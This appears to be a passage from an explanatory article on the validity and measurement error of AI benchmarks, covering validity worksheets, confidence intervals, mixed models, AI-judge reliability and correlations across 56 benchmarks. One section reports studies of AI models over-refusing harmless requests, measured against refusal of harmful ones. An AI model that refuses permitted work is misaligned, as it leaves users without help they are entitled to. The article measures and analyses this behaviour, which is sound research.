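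In the content module, the designer builds the pool of items and explains how each item provides evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. An item doesn't provide that evidence if a model can get it right for some other reason. If the council uses its published policy as the test document and a model was trained on that policy, a correct answer does not show that the model used the document. The designer could change details, so that a £60 permit costs £74 in the test version, and check which figure the model gives.

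Another check is to ask the same questions with and without the document. Dong, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *BENCHCOMPASS*, using a benchmark about payment rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14.6% of the scenario questions right without the source text and 89.6% with it. Some of the gap could have come from correct answers that did not match the expected wording, so the researchers examined 20 answers that were marked wrong without the text, on questions the model got right with it, and found substantive errors in 19. On simpler multiple-choice questions the model scored 80% without the text, so a correct answer to one of those would be weak evidence that it had used a document.

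The pool can also be lopsided. *BenchBrowser* (2026) searched a collection of 70,000 benchmark items and found that, for most capabilities, some facets were heavily over-represented and others nearly absent. If the pool were full of questions about permit fees, the council would learn little about how well a model answers questions about exemptions for disabled residents.

Designers often support their items with expert review. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recruited 221 practitioners from 45 countries to rate *L2-Bench*, a benchmark on designing language lessons. On average, the practitioners rated the tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the scoring criteria 4.18 for adequacy. This is good evidence that the tasks look realistic to people who know the job. But each item had only about three raters, who did not agree strongly with each other, so the ratings support the benchmark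 as a whole better than they support any single item.

### Instructions and selection

The adaptation module covers how the designer instructs or otherwise prepares the models before they answer, which may include putting worked examples in the prompt or training the models further on similar items. The main risk is putting some models at a disadvantage unrelated to the construct. Some models respond badly to particular prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format.

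The council tells every model to answer only from the document, and to say so if the answer is not there. Without the second part, a best guess would arguably be an acceptable response. The council's justification is that the website would use the same instruction. To support this choice, staff could try three wordings in a pilot and check that the same models do well under each. If one model moves from last place to first when "policy" replaces "document", the ranking reflects the wording more than the models' faithfulness.

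A designer could also reasonably give each model the wording that suits it best, because the council would adjust the prompt for whichever model it bought. Liu and colleagues' framework does not prescribe which comparison to use, but it requires designers to say which one they chose and why.

The assembly module specifies which items from the pool the models receive. Using every item is simplest, but the council has 300 questions, including 60 that the policies do not answer, and a person needs about five minutes to check each response. Checking the responses from five models would take 125 hours. The council has 50 hours available, which is enough for 120 questions per model.

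A random draw of 120 questions would include about 24 of the unanswerable ones, so a single response would change a model's result on them by about four percentage points. To have enough evidence about both kinds of question, the designer instead uses all 60 unanswerable questions and a random 60 of the others. Unanswerable questions were a fifth of the pool but are now half of the test, so an overall average no longer describes the pool. To support the selection, staff could spend another 15 hours checking one model's answers to the remaining 180 questions and see whether the smaller set gives similar results for each kind.

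### From answers to a score

The evidence module has two parts. *Extraction* means turning one response into a score, and *accumulation* means combining the scores.

For extraction, the designer first chooses what to record. This is usually the text of the answer, but it could also be the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers, or the time it takes to respond. The designer then needs a rule for turning the record into evidence. The council could have a program compare the words of each answer with the words of the document, which would be easy to run but could give a wrong answer a high score. For example, if the policy says that residents over 75 do not pay for a permit and the model writes that residents over 65 do not pay, almost every word matches even though the answer is wrong.

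Council staff mark each factual statement in a response as supported or unsupported by the document. A response passes if it has no unsupported statements and either answers the question or, if the document doesn't contain the answer, says so. Two people could mark the same 50 responses separately to see whether the rule is clear enough to apply.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and its verdicts need their own supporting evidence. Edgell and colleagues compared their judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with the majority vote of practitioners and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.746, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the practitioners agreed much less with one another (0.362 by a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha), and when they marked the experts' own reference answers, they passed them on only 80.9% of the criteria. Edgell and colleagues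 take this as a sign of how complex teaching is. It could also mean that some criteria are vague, in which case the judge's agreement with the majority would show only that it applies vague criteria the way most practitioners do.

Dong and colleagues had people check 255 of their judge's decisions, and the checkers accepted 251. The checkers could see the judge's verdicts, which weakens this as evidence that the judge was accurate. Among questions that leading models had failed when given the source text, the researchers had also dropped any case on which reviewers disagreed.

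Accumulation can spoil good item scores. Suppose two of the council's models get these results:

| | Answerable questions passed | Unanswerable questions passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Model B | 44 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 84 of 120 (70%) |

The averages are equal, but Model A failed 32 of the questions that the policies do not cover, typically by inventing a rule, while Model B failed only 20. The council cares most about invented rules, so it should prefer B, though it might well decide that neither model can work unsupervised. The designer can justify reporting two results, each with its own minimum, because a helpful answer to one question does not compensate for a false rule in another.

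Penalties do not necessarily solve this. In Edgell and colleagues' benchmark, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$ between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things that a response should not do. The score for a task is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the positive weights add up to 40, and that a response does everything right but also reveals private data, which has a weight of −10. It scores 30/40, or 75%. If this happens in one task out of 50, and the model is otherwise perfect, its average falls by only half a percentage point. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that their overall score under-represents such violations.

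### The worksheet

Liu and colleagues put this into a worksheet of 20 questions. Two are about intended use. The capability, content, adaptation and assembly modules have three each, one for describing, one for justifying and one for supporting. The evidence module has six, with a set of three for extraction and another for accumulation.

For the content module, the justification question is "How does each test item elicit evidence about its target capabilities?" For extraction, it is "How does the extracted evidence capture the capabilities of interest?" A developer who chose a metric because it is widely used will find the extraction question hard to answer.

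Developers can fill in the worksheet while they design a benchmark, and users or outside researchers can fill it in later from published documents. It begins by recording who is answering and what sources they used, so readers can tell a developer's account from an outsider's reconstruction.

Liu and colleagues say that the worksheet "is not a checklist" and that nobody has to answer every question perfectly. Even a blank can be useful. If the council never compared its 120 questions with the full 300, readers can see from a blank under "support" that the selection is untested. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* similarly describes the limitations of its physics test as gaps in the current evidence.

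### Three older benchmarks

Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three existing benchmarks. These are old, so the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for describing current practice. BoolQ (2019) is a set of yes-or-no questions from real users. SuperGLUE (2019), which includes BoolQ, was presented as a test of general language understanding, which Raji and colleagues disputed. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022) started with 15 datasets, again including BoolQ, and its developers wanted to assess language models "in their totality".

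For each benchmark, one researcher read the paper that introduced it, then reread the paper while filling in the worksheet. At least two others checked the answers against the paper, and the group discussed anything unclear.

They found little in any of the three papers about who should use the results or how. HELM's developers explicitly left this to users. That is understandable for a benchmark with such broad aims, but makes it hard to judge whether the developers chose the right things to measure.

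SuperGLUE describes one of its datasets as a causal reasoning task, but it does not define causal reasoning or explain what it contributes to understanding language. If a model does badly on the dataset, a reader cannot tell whether the model is weak at language, causal reasoning or both. HELM does better by linking its overall aim of "practical utility" to seven narrower capabilities. But it describes one of these, accuracy, as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which defines the construct by its own measurement.

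HELM's measure of social bias is a clear case of a poorly justified link between items and construct. HELM counts words in the models' output that are associated with demographic groups, such as "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people, and compares the counts with an equal split between groups. Its developers described the word lists well, but Liu and colleagues found little justification for the choice of groups or for treating an equal split as unbiased.

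They also found no justification for using BoolQ to measure bias, which its creators did not design it to do. BoolQ is an odd choice for this because a "yes" or "no" answer contains no names to count.

The instructions also varied between benchmarks. HELM put the same five worked examples in the prompt for every model. BoolQ and SuperGLUE let users decide how to prepare their models, so two teams could report results on the same benchmark after quite different preparation.

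HELM uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and Liu and colleagues found no description of how its developers selected them. A random sample would probably be harmless, but readers of the paper cannot rule out a harmful selection, such as the first 1,000 items of a file sorted by topic.

When the developers gave reasons for their metrics, they mostly called them "standard" or "default", or said they were following earlier work. Reusing a metric is useful for comparing new results with old ones, but it is not evidence that the metric captures the construct, especially if the earlier researchers defined the construct differently. The developers also reported hardly any validity evidence for their other choices, and where they acknowledged the need for it, they left it to future work.

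These are gaps in what the papers report, and the choices behind them may have been good. Liu and colleagues did not check websites or code, where the developers may have explained some of those choices. The mismatch between BoolQ and bias is more serious than the missing account of the 1,000 items, because a better description would not fix the mismatch.

### Has anyone built a benchmark this way?

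Three benchmarks are a small sample, and the same people wrote the questions, chose the benchmarks and interpreted the papers. None of the three generates new items over time, as some benchmarks do. More importantly, all three were already finished, so the case studies do not test whether developers who use the worksheet build more valid benchmarks. They show that it can help a careful reader find missing justifications, but not whether it helps anyone understand a score. Liu and colleagues suggest user studies on that question as future work.

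The framework also leaves out matters that developers must handle separately, such as reliability and whether the people who wrote the data consented to its use. Liu and colleagues admit that the documentation and validation experiments could be expensive and slow, which might discourage people from making benchmarks, and that some may still treat the worksheet as a checklist. The concern about expense is not new, since *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) calls the educational original "a highly complex methodology".

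No one appears to have reported building a 2025 or 2026 benchmark with the framework. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) summarises it. Li and colleagues mention it as a way to think through and record design decisions, but they used their workshop instead. Dong and colleagues cite it in passing. The closest example is a test of language models in pedagogy, which Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues built using evidence-centred design itself rather than the framework (*A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, 2024).

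Still, some recent developers do much of what the worksheet requires. Dong and colleagues had four payment specialists review 506 candidate items, of which they admitted 306, and Edgell and colleagues checked both their items and their judge. Neither team says it followed the framework. Well-resourced teams can evidently do this work without it, but it is unknown whether a less careful team would do the same if it used the worksheet.

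## How much of a benchmark score is measurement error?

Suppose a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 items correctly, so its score is 80%. The usual measure of random error in such a score is its standard error. When each item scores 1 or 0, this is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the score and $n$ is the number of items. The standard error is therefore about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If researchers kept drawing new sets of 200 items and computing the interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool of possible items.

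*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that this calculation assumes that the items are a random sample from a much larger pool, are chosen independently of one another, and are numerous enough for their average score to be roughly normally distributed. The interval also assumes that the answers were marked correctly. The formula is unreliable when there are few items. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

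### Related items and repeated runs

Suppose the 200 items are five questions on each of 40 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets all five right or all five wrong on every passage, there are only 40 independent observations. The standard error rises to 6.3 points, and the interval runs from about 68% to 92%.

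Most cases are less extreme, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error for them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i d_{ic}\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$ minus the model's average score. The inner sum adds these differences within one group. They partly cancel if the model gets some items right and others wrong, but build up if it tends to get them all right or all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made little difference (0.46 to 0.51).

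Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Running every item $K$ times reduces this noise, but not the error that comes from having only $n$ items:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance between runs of the same item. If each accounts for half of the total variance in the example, five runs reduce the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.2, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.0. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.3, which is too low because answers to the same question are correlated.

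Setting the model's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness without repeated runs, but Miller advises against it because it can change the model's expected score and can turn noise between runs into differences between items, which reruns cannot average away.

Some developers make a different mistake by reporting only the spread between reruns. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. If both models give the same answers every time, reruns will show no spread, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed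 the results and found that these intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Accuracy on these items, or on items like them?

An interval based on reruns is right for benchmark accuracy but wrong for generalised accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is its performance on all the potential items similar to them.

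Benchmark accuracy covers only the items in the benchmark, so its measurement error comes only from variation between runs. With five runs per item, the example has a standard error of 0.9 points and an interval from 78.2% to 81.8%. Generalised accuracy treats the items as a sample from a larger set, which adds error from the choice of items and widens the interval to 75.7% to 84.3%. Both intervals are correct, but readers need to know which one a table reports to tell whether the result applies beyond the benchmark's items. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

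Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark's own items matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are all public. Most published claims need at least generalised accuracy.

Even generalised accuracy falls short of the broad reading of a score. If all 200 items are multiple-choice arithmetic, it is accuracy on more items of that kind. Developers also seldom draw their items at random from a defined pool, so "similar items" often means little more than items the same people might have written in the same way.

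### A model with abilities and difficulties

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one is

$$y_{mir} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{mi})$$

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_b^2)$$

- $y_{mir}$ is 1 if model $m$ gets item $i$ right on run $r$, and 0 if it does not.
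- $p_{mi}$ is the model's chance of getting that item right on any one run. The Bernoulli distribution is a weighted coin toss, and it accounts for the variation between runs: a model with $p_{mi} = 0.7$ fails about three runs in ten.
- $\theta_m$ is the model's ability.
- $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. It is a "random effect", meaning that the analyst treats the items as draws from a wider set whose difficulties vary with variance $\sigma_b^2$.
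- The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the formula never predicts a chance below 0 or above 1.

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of success on an item of average difficulty and a 50% chance on an item with a difficulty of 2. Its generalised accuracy is its chance of success averaged over the whole range of difficulties. If $\sigma_b = 2$, this is about 78%, which is below 88% because hard items lower the average by more than easy ones raise it.

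Fitting all the models together makes the estimates more precise. If 21 out of 22 models fail an item, the item is probably hard, so the last model failing it too is weak evidence that the model is poor. Item response models build on the same idea.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were much wider than necessary.

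The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions, such as normally distributed question difficulties, and NIST claims the advantage only when the model is well specified. Researchers can check whether an interval contains the true accuracy in a simulation, but not for a real AI model, because nobody knows its accuracy on every possible science question.

The method can also identify where the error comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin task, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions than on Formal Fallacies. Extra runs would therefore reduce error more on Formal Fallacies, and extra questions would reduce it more on the penguin task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult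 the questions were for the models.

Larger mixed models add layers for topics or whole benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that got 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The layered model put overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two domains. The lower figure reflects a different choice of weights, though the paper presents it as correcting an overestimate. Someone has to decide how much coding should count, because the data don't determine it.

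### Is one model better than another?

Suppose a second model gets 168 of the same 200 items right, or 84%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points with an interval from −3.5 to 11.5, so the second model may be no better. But both models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item:

| | Only the second model is right | Only the first model is right | 95% interval for the difference |
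|---|---|---|---|
| The models usually agree | 10 items | 2 items | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| The models often disagree | 24 items | 16 items | −2.2 to 10.2 points |

The totals are 160 and 168 in both rows, so readers can't tell from the published scores alone which interval applies. Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs 969 independent items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

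Selective reporting adds an error that no interval covers. If the noise between runs has a standard error of 2 points, a developer who ran the 200 items 27 times and published the best run would gain about 4 points. Twenty-seven attempts is realistic. Messing cites research that documented 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and only the top scorer was published.

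### Prompts and parsers

All of these calculations hold the prompt and the scoring program fixed. Messing gave models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with four versions of the instructions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The wording of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of questions accounted for about 80%.

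A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses ran on until they hit the length limit, so the scoring program never found an answer. Messing excluded this version, but calculated that counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Some apparent sensitivity to prompts may therefore be the scoring program's failure to read answers. A developer who used only the fifth version would see a low score and might blame the models. Developers can easily catch this problem by counting the responses that the program could not parse.

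Adding more items does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, Messing used a single AI judge and a single prompt to estimate how often one answer beats another. The reference value was the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the nominal 95% intervals contained that value, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt.

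### Human raters and AI judges

When people mark the responses, their disagreement is another source of error, and simple percentages can hide it. Suppose two raters each mark 94% of responses as safe, and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 88.7% by chance, just by calling nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.900 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.11$$

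where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this is very poor. The raters agree about the obvious cases and hardly at all about which responses are unsafe.

The right agreement statistic depends on how raters were assigned to items. Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two raters marked every item. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends Fleiss' kappa for simple categories when raters rotate but each item gets the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha when that number varies. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation it examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

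AI judges are cheaper, and developers can rerun them as often as they like, but reruns only reduce the noise between runs, which is a smaller problem than the choice of judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in an AI judge's individual scores came from the judge scoring the same question differently on different runs. This noise matters a lot for a single verdict but mostly averages out over hundreds of items. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, it made up less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while differences connected with the choice of judge made up 73%.

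Some measurement error comes from how harshly judges mark. A judge who marks every model down by the same amount distorts the scores but leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas judges who favour different models make the ranking less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that LLM judges tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and can prefer longer answers or a particular style.

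Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this does to a benchmark with a single judge. Reliability here is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. As the number of items grows, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to real differences and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to judges favouring different models. The number of items does not appear in the formula, so adding items cannot raise the limit.

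Anand estimated the limit from 350,000 scores, each from 0 to 5, that judges gave to answers on four sets of items. With nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, the limits ran from 0.60 to 0.79, all below the conventional standard of 0.8. With only the six current judges, they ran from 0.80 to 0.93 after rounding, and only the set from the chat benchmark MT-Bench fell slightly below the standard. A single good judge is therefore often adequate for ranking models that differ a lot, but less adequate for similar models, because the real differences between them are smaller.

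Having the judge pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the limit to 0.986. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so the developer has to show the judge every pair in both orders.

Anand also found that the service relaying requests to the judges had stored their replies, so 99.8% of the "repeat" judgments were initially copies of earlier ones. This would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

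Averaging over several judges reduces the errors they do not share, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers that they all have. To correct for that, the developer needs human marks on at least some responses. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against computing statistics from raw judge scores and offers a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, if people mark a random sample of the responses and their pass rate is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's on the same sample, the analyst subtracts 6 points from the judge's overall pass rate. The confidence interval also has to include the error in that adjustment.

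### Agents

Imagine two agents that both complete 70% of 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every task. Over five attempts at each task, A succeeds every time on 70 tasks, and B on only about 17, since $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. A company could use A only for the 70 tasks it can do, but there is no set of tasks on which B is reliable.

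Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to report this difference. Its signatories tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They use "reliability" for a property of the agent, which is distinct from the reliability of a measurement, and divide it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures and severity of the harm when the agent fails. B's inconsistency is a property of B, and averaging over more runs gives a better estimate of its 70% but hides the inconsistency, which is what a user most needs to know about.

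In models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The Princeton University group calls these findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The findings also do not cover the much stronger agents of 2026, but they show that a developer cannot infer consistency from accuracy.

Agent benchmarks also have more places for error to enter. An AI model may write the tasks, another may play the customer whom the agent has to serve, and a third may judge the result. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes that the losses multiply:

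$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left. The paper calls this calculation a heuristic, not a theorem, but even "heuristic" may overstate its reliability, because nobody can measure validity as a percentage at each stage, and errors from different stages can overlap or cancel out. The paper could not estimate the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups it examined.

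The individual failures it collects are better evidence. Changing the AI model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. On one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Enough tasks and runs would make the confidence interval around that 38% very narrow, but the score would still be no evidence that the agents could book a flight.

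### What a reader needs

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, treats an evaluation's result as a table of items rather than a pair of scores. The table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute most of the other figures from it.

| What to report | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Number of items, and the group each belongs to | The standard error, with a correction for related items |
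| The score on every item in every run | The separate contributions of items and runs, and the intervals for benchmark and generalised accuracy |
| Item scores for all the models compared | The interval for the difference between any two models |
| Scores under each prompt or harness, and the number of unparsed responses | How much the result depends on the set-up |
| Each rater's or judge's marks, including any human checks | Agreement, harshness, favouritism and a corrected score |
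| How many versions and runs the developer tried before choosing one | How much selection may have raised the score |

The developer should also state which kind of accuracy any published interval refers to. Some benchmarks must keep their items secret so that models cannot train on them, but their developers can still publish the scores under anonymous item numbers, with a label for each group of related items.

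## How can researchers test what a benchmark measures?

Researchers can look for convergent and discriminant evidence of what a benchmark measures by checking which other scores rise and fall with it. A narrow confidence interval shows only that the benchmark would give a similar score again, whatever it measures.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske turned this idea into a research design in 1959. Researchers measure several constructs ("traits"), each with several methods, and put all the correlations between the scores in one table. For example, a developer might test 50 models for reasoning and for freedom from bias, measuring each construct with a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test scored by an AI judge.

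| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Bias, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.88) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Bias, written | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation of a test with a repeat of itself. These are all high, so noise does not explain the low figures elsewhere.

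The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.60 despite their different formats. This is higher than any correlation between a reasoning test and a bias test, as it should be if reasoning is a separate construct. The multiple-choice bias test fails the same comparison, because it correlates at 0.55 with the multiple-choice reasoning test but at only 0.25 with the other bias test.

The rest of the table suggests why. Tests of different constructs correlate at 0.50 or 0.55 when they share a format, but at 0.15 or 0.20 when they do not, so a good part of each score probably reflects skill with the format. A developer with only the two multiple-choice tests would have seen only their correlation of 0.55, and might have concluded that models that reason well are less biased.

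### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to 56 existing benchmarks. Developers rarely build the same test in several formats, so existing benchmarks leave gaps in the table. No validated benchmark of reasoning or bias exists to compare the others with, either. The researchers therefore grouped benchmarks under shared labels and compared the groups. They used HELM's categories where they could and otherwise relied on the developers' own descriptions. For example, they put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". They sorted 17 capability benchmarks under four labels and 39 safety benchmarks under seven.

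They ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark, then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48 for the main analysis. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM's published results because of a problem with answer formats. One of these four was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. Its instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

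Desai and colleagues first compared how the benchmarks rank the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s two ranks. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Ranks are useful here because ten points on one benchmark may be a much bigger gap than ten points on another.

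Rank correlation uses only total scores. For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong item scores, the researchers also fitted a one-parameter item response model:

$$P(Y_{mi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

As in the mixed model from the previous section, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability $\theta_m$ minus the item's difficulty $b_i$. The name refers to the fact that items differ only in difficulty.

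They fitted this equation to each pair of benchmarks in two ways, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If the two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model's results on one should help to predict its results on the other, and separate abilities should add nothing. To check, they hid 20% of the responses and predicted them from the rest. Their measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The quantity of interest is

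$$\Delta AUC = AUC_{\text{separate}} - AUC_{\text{shared}}$$

A value near zero means that one ability describes the pair about as well as two.

### Which benchmarks go together?

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
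| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree about which models are better. Their average rank correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The same company's model could therefore rank high on one bias benchmark and low on another.

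Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Except for summarisation, benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks with the same label. In the item-level results, a reasoning benchmark differed no more from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark. The labels may still describe different abilities, but the benchmarks do not distinguish them in these models.

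Refusal and over-refusal are much easier to distinguish. Models score higher on refusal benchmarks when they turn down harmful requests, and higher on over-refusal benchmarks when they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. This is good evidence that a developer should report both scores, but weaker evidence that they measure separate traits, because a single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. The equation with one shared ability cannot represent a negative correlation, which may partly explain the large gain of 0.062. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they do not describe doing so for refusal or over-refusal.

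### How much is the format?

To separate the effect of the construct from that of the answer format, Desai and colleagues compared every pair of benchmarks drawn from those labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They recorded whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, or free text scored by an AI judge), then used both to predict the pair's correlation. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for the construct. When they reduced format to whether an AI judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct's fell to −0.058.

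The second pair of figures needs caution because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. In this sample, the benchmarks scored by a judge are therefore almost the same set as the benchmarks about refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench suite, clustered with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests. A format effect would produce this result, but it is only one benchmark. The comparison with three formats is better evidence, since the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and short-answer items.

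The choice of judge does not seem to explain the result. All nine of the study's main findings held when a different judge replaced the default one on four benchmarks.

Bias benchmarks show a similar pattern. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two tests of gender bias should correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of racial bias. Instead, the correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender scores from different benchmarks. The weak correlation between gender tests is the problem, since a strong correlation between gender and race scores could mean that a model is equally prejudiced about both.

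### Safety scores that follow general capability

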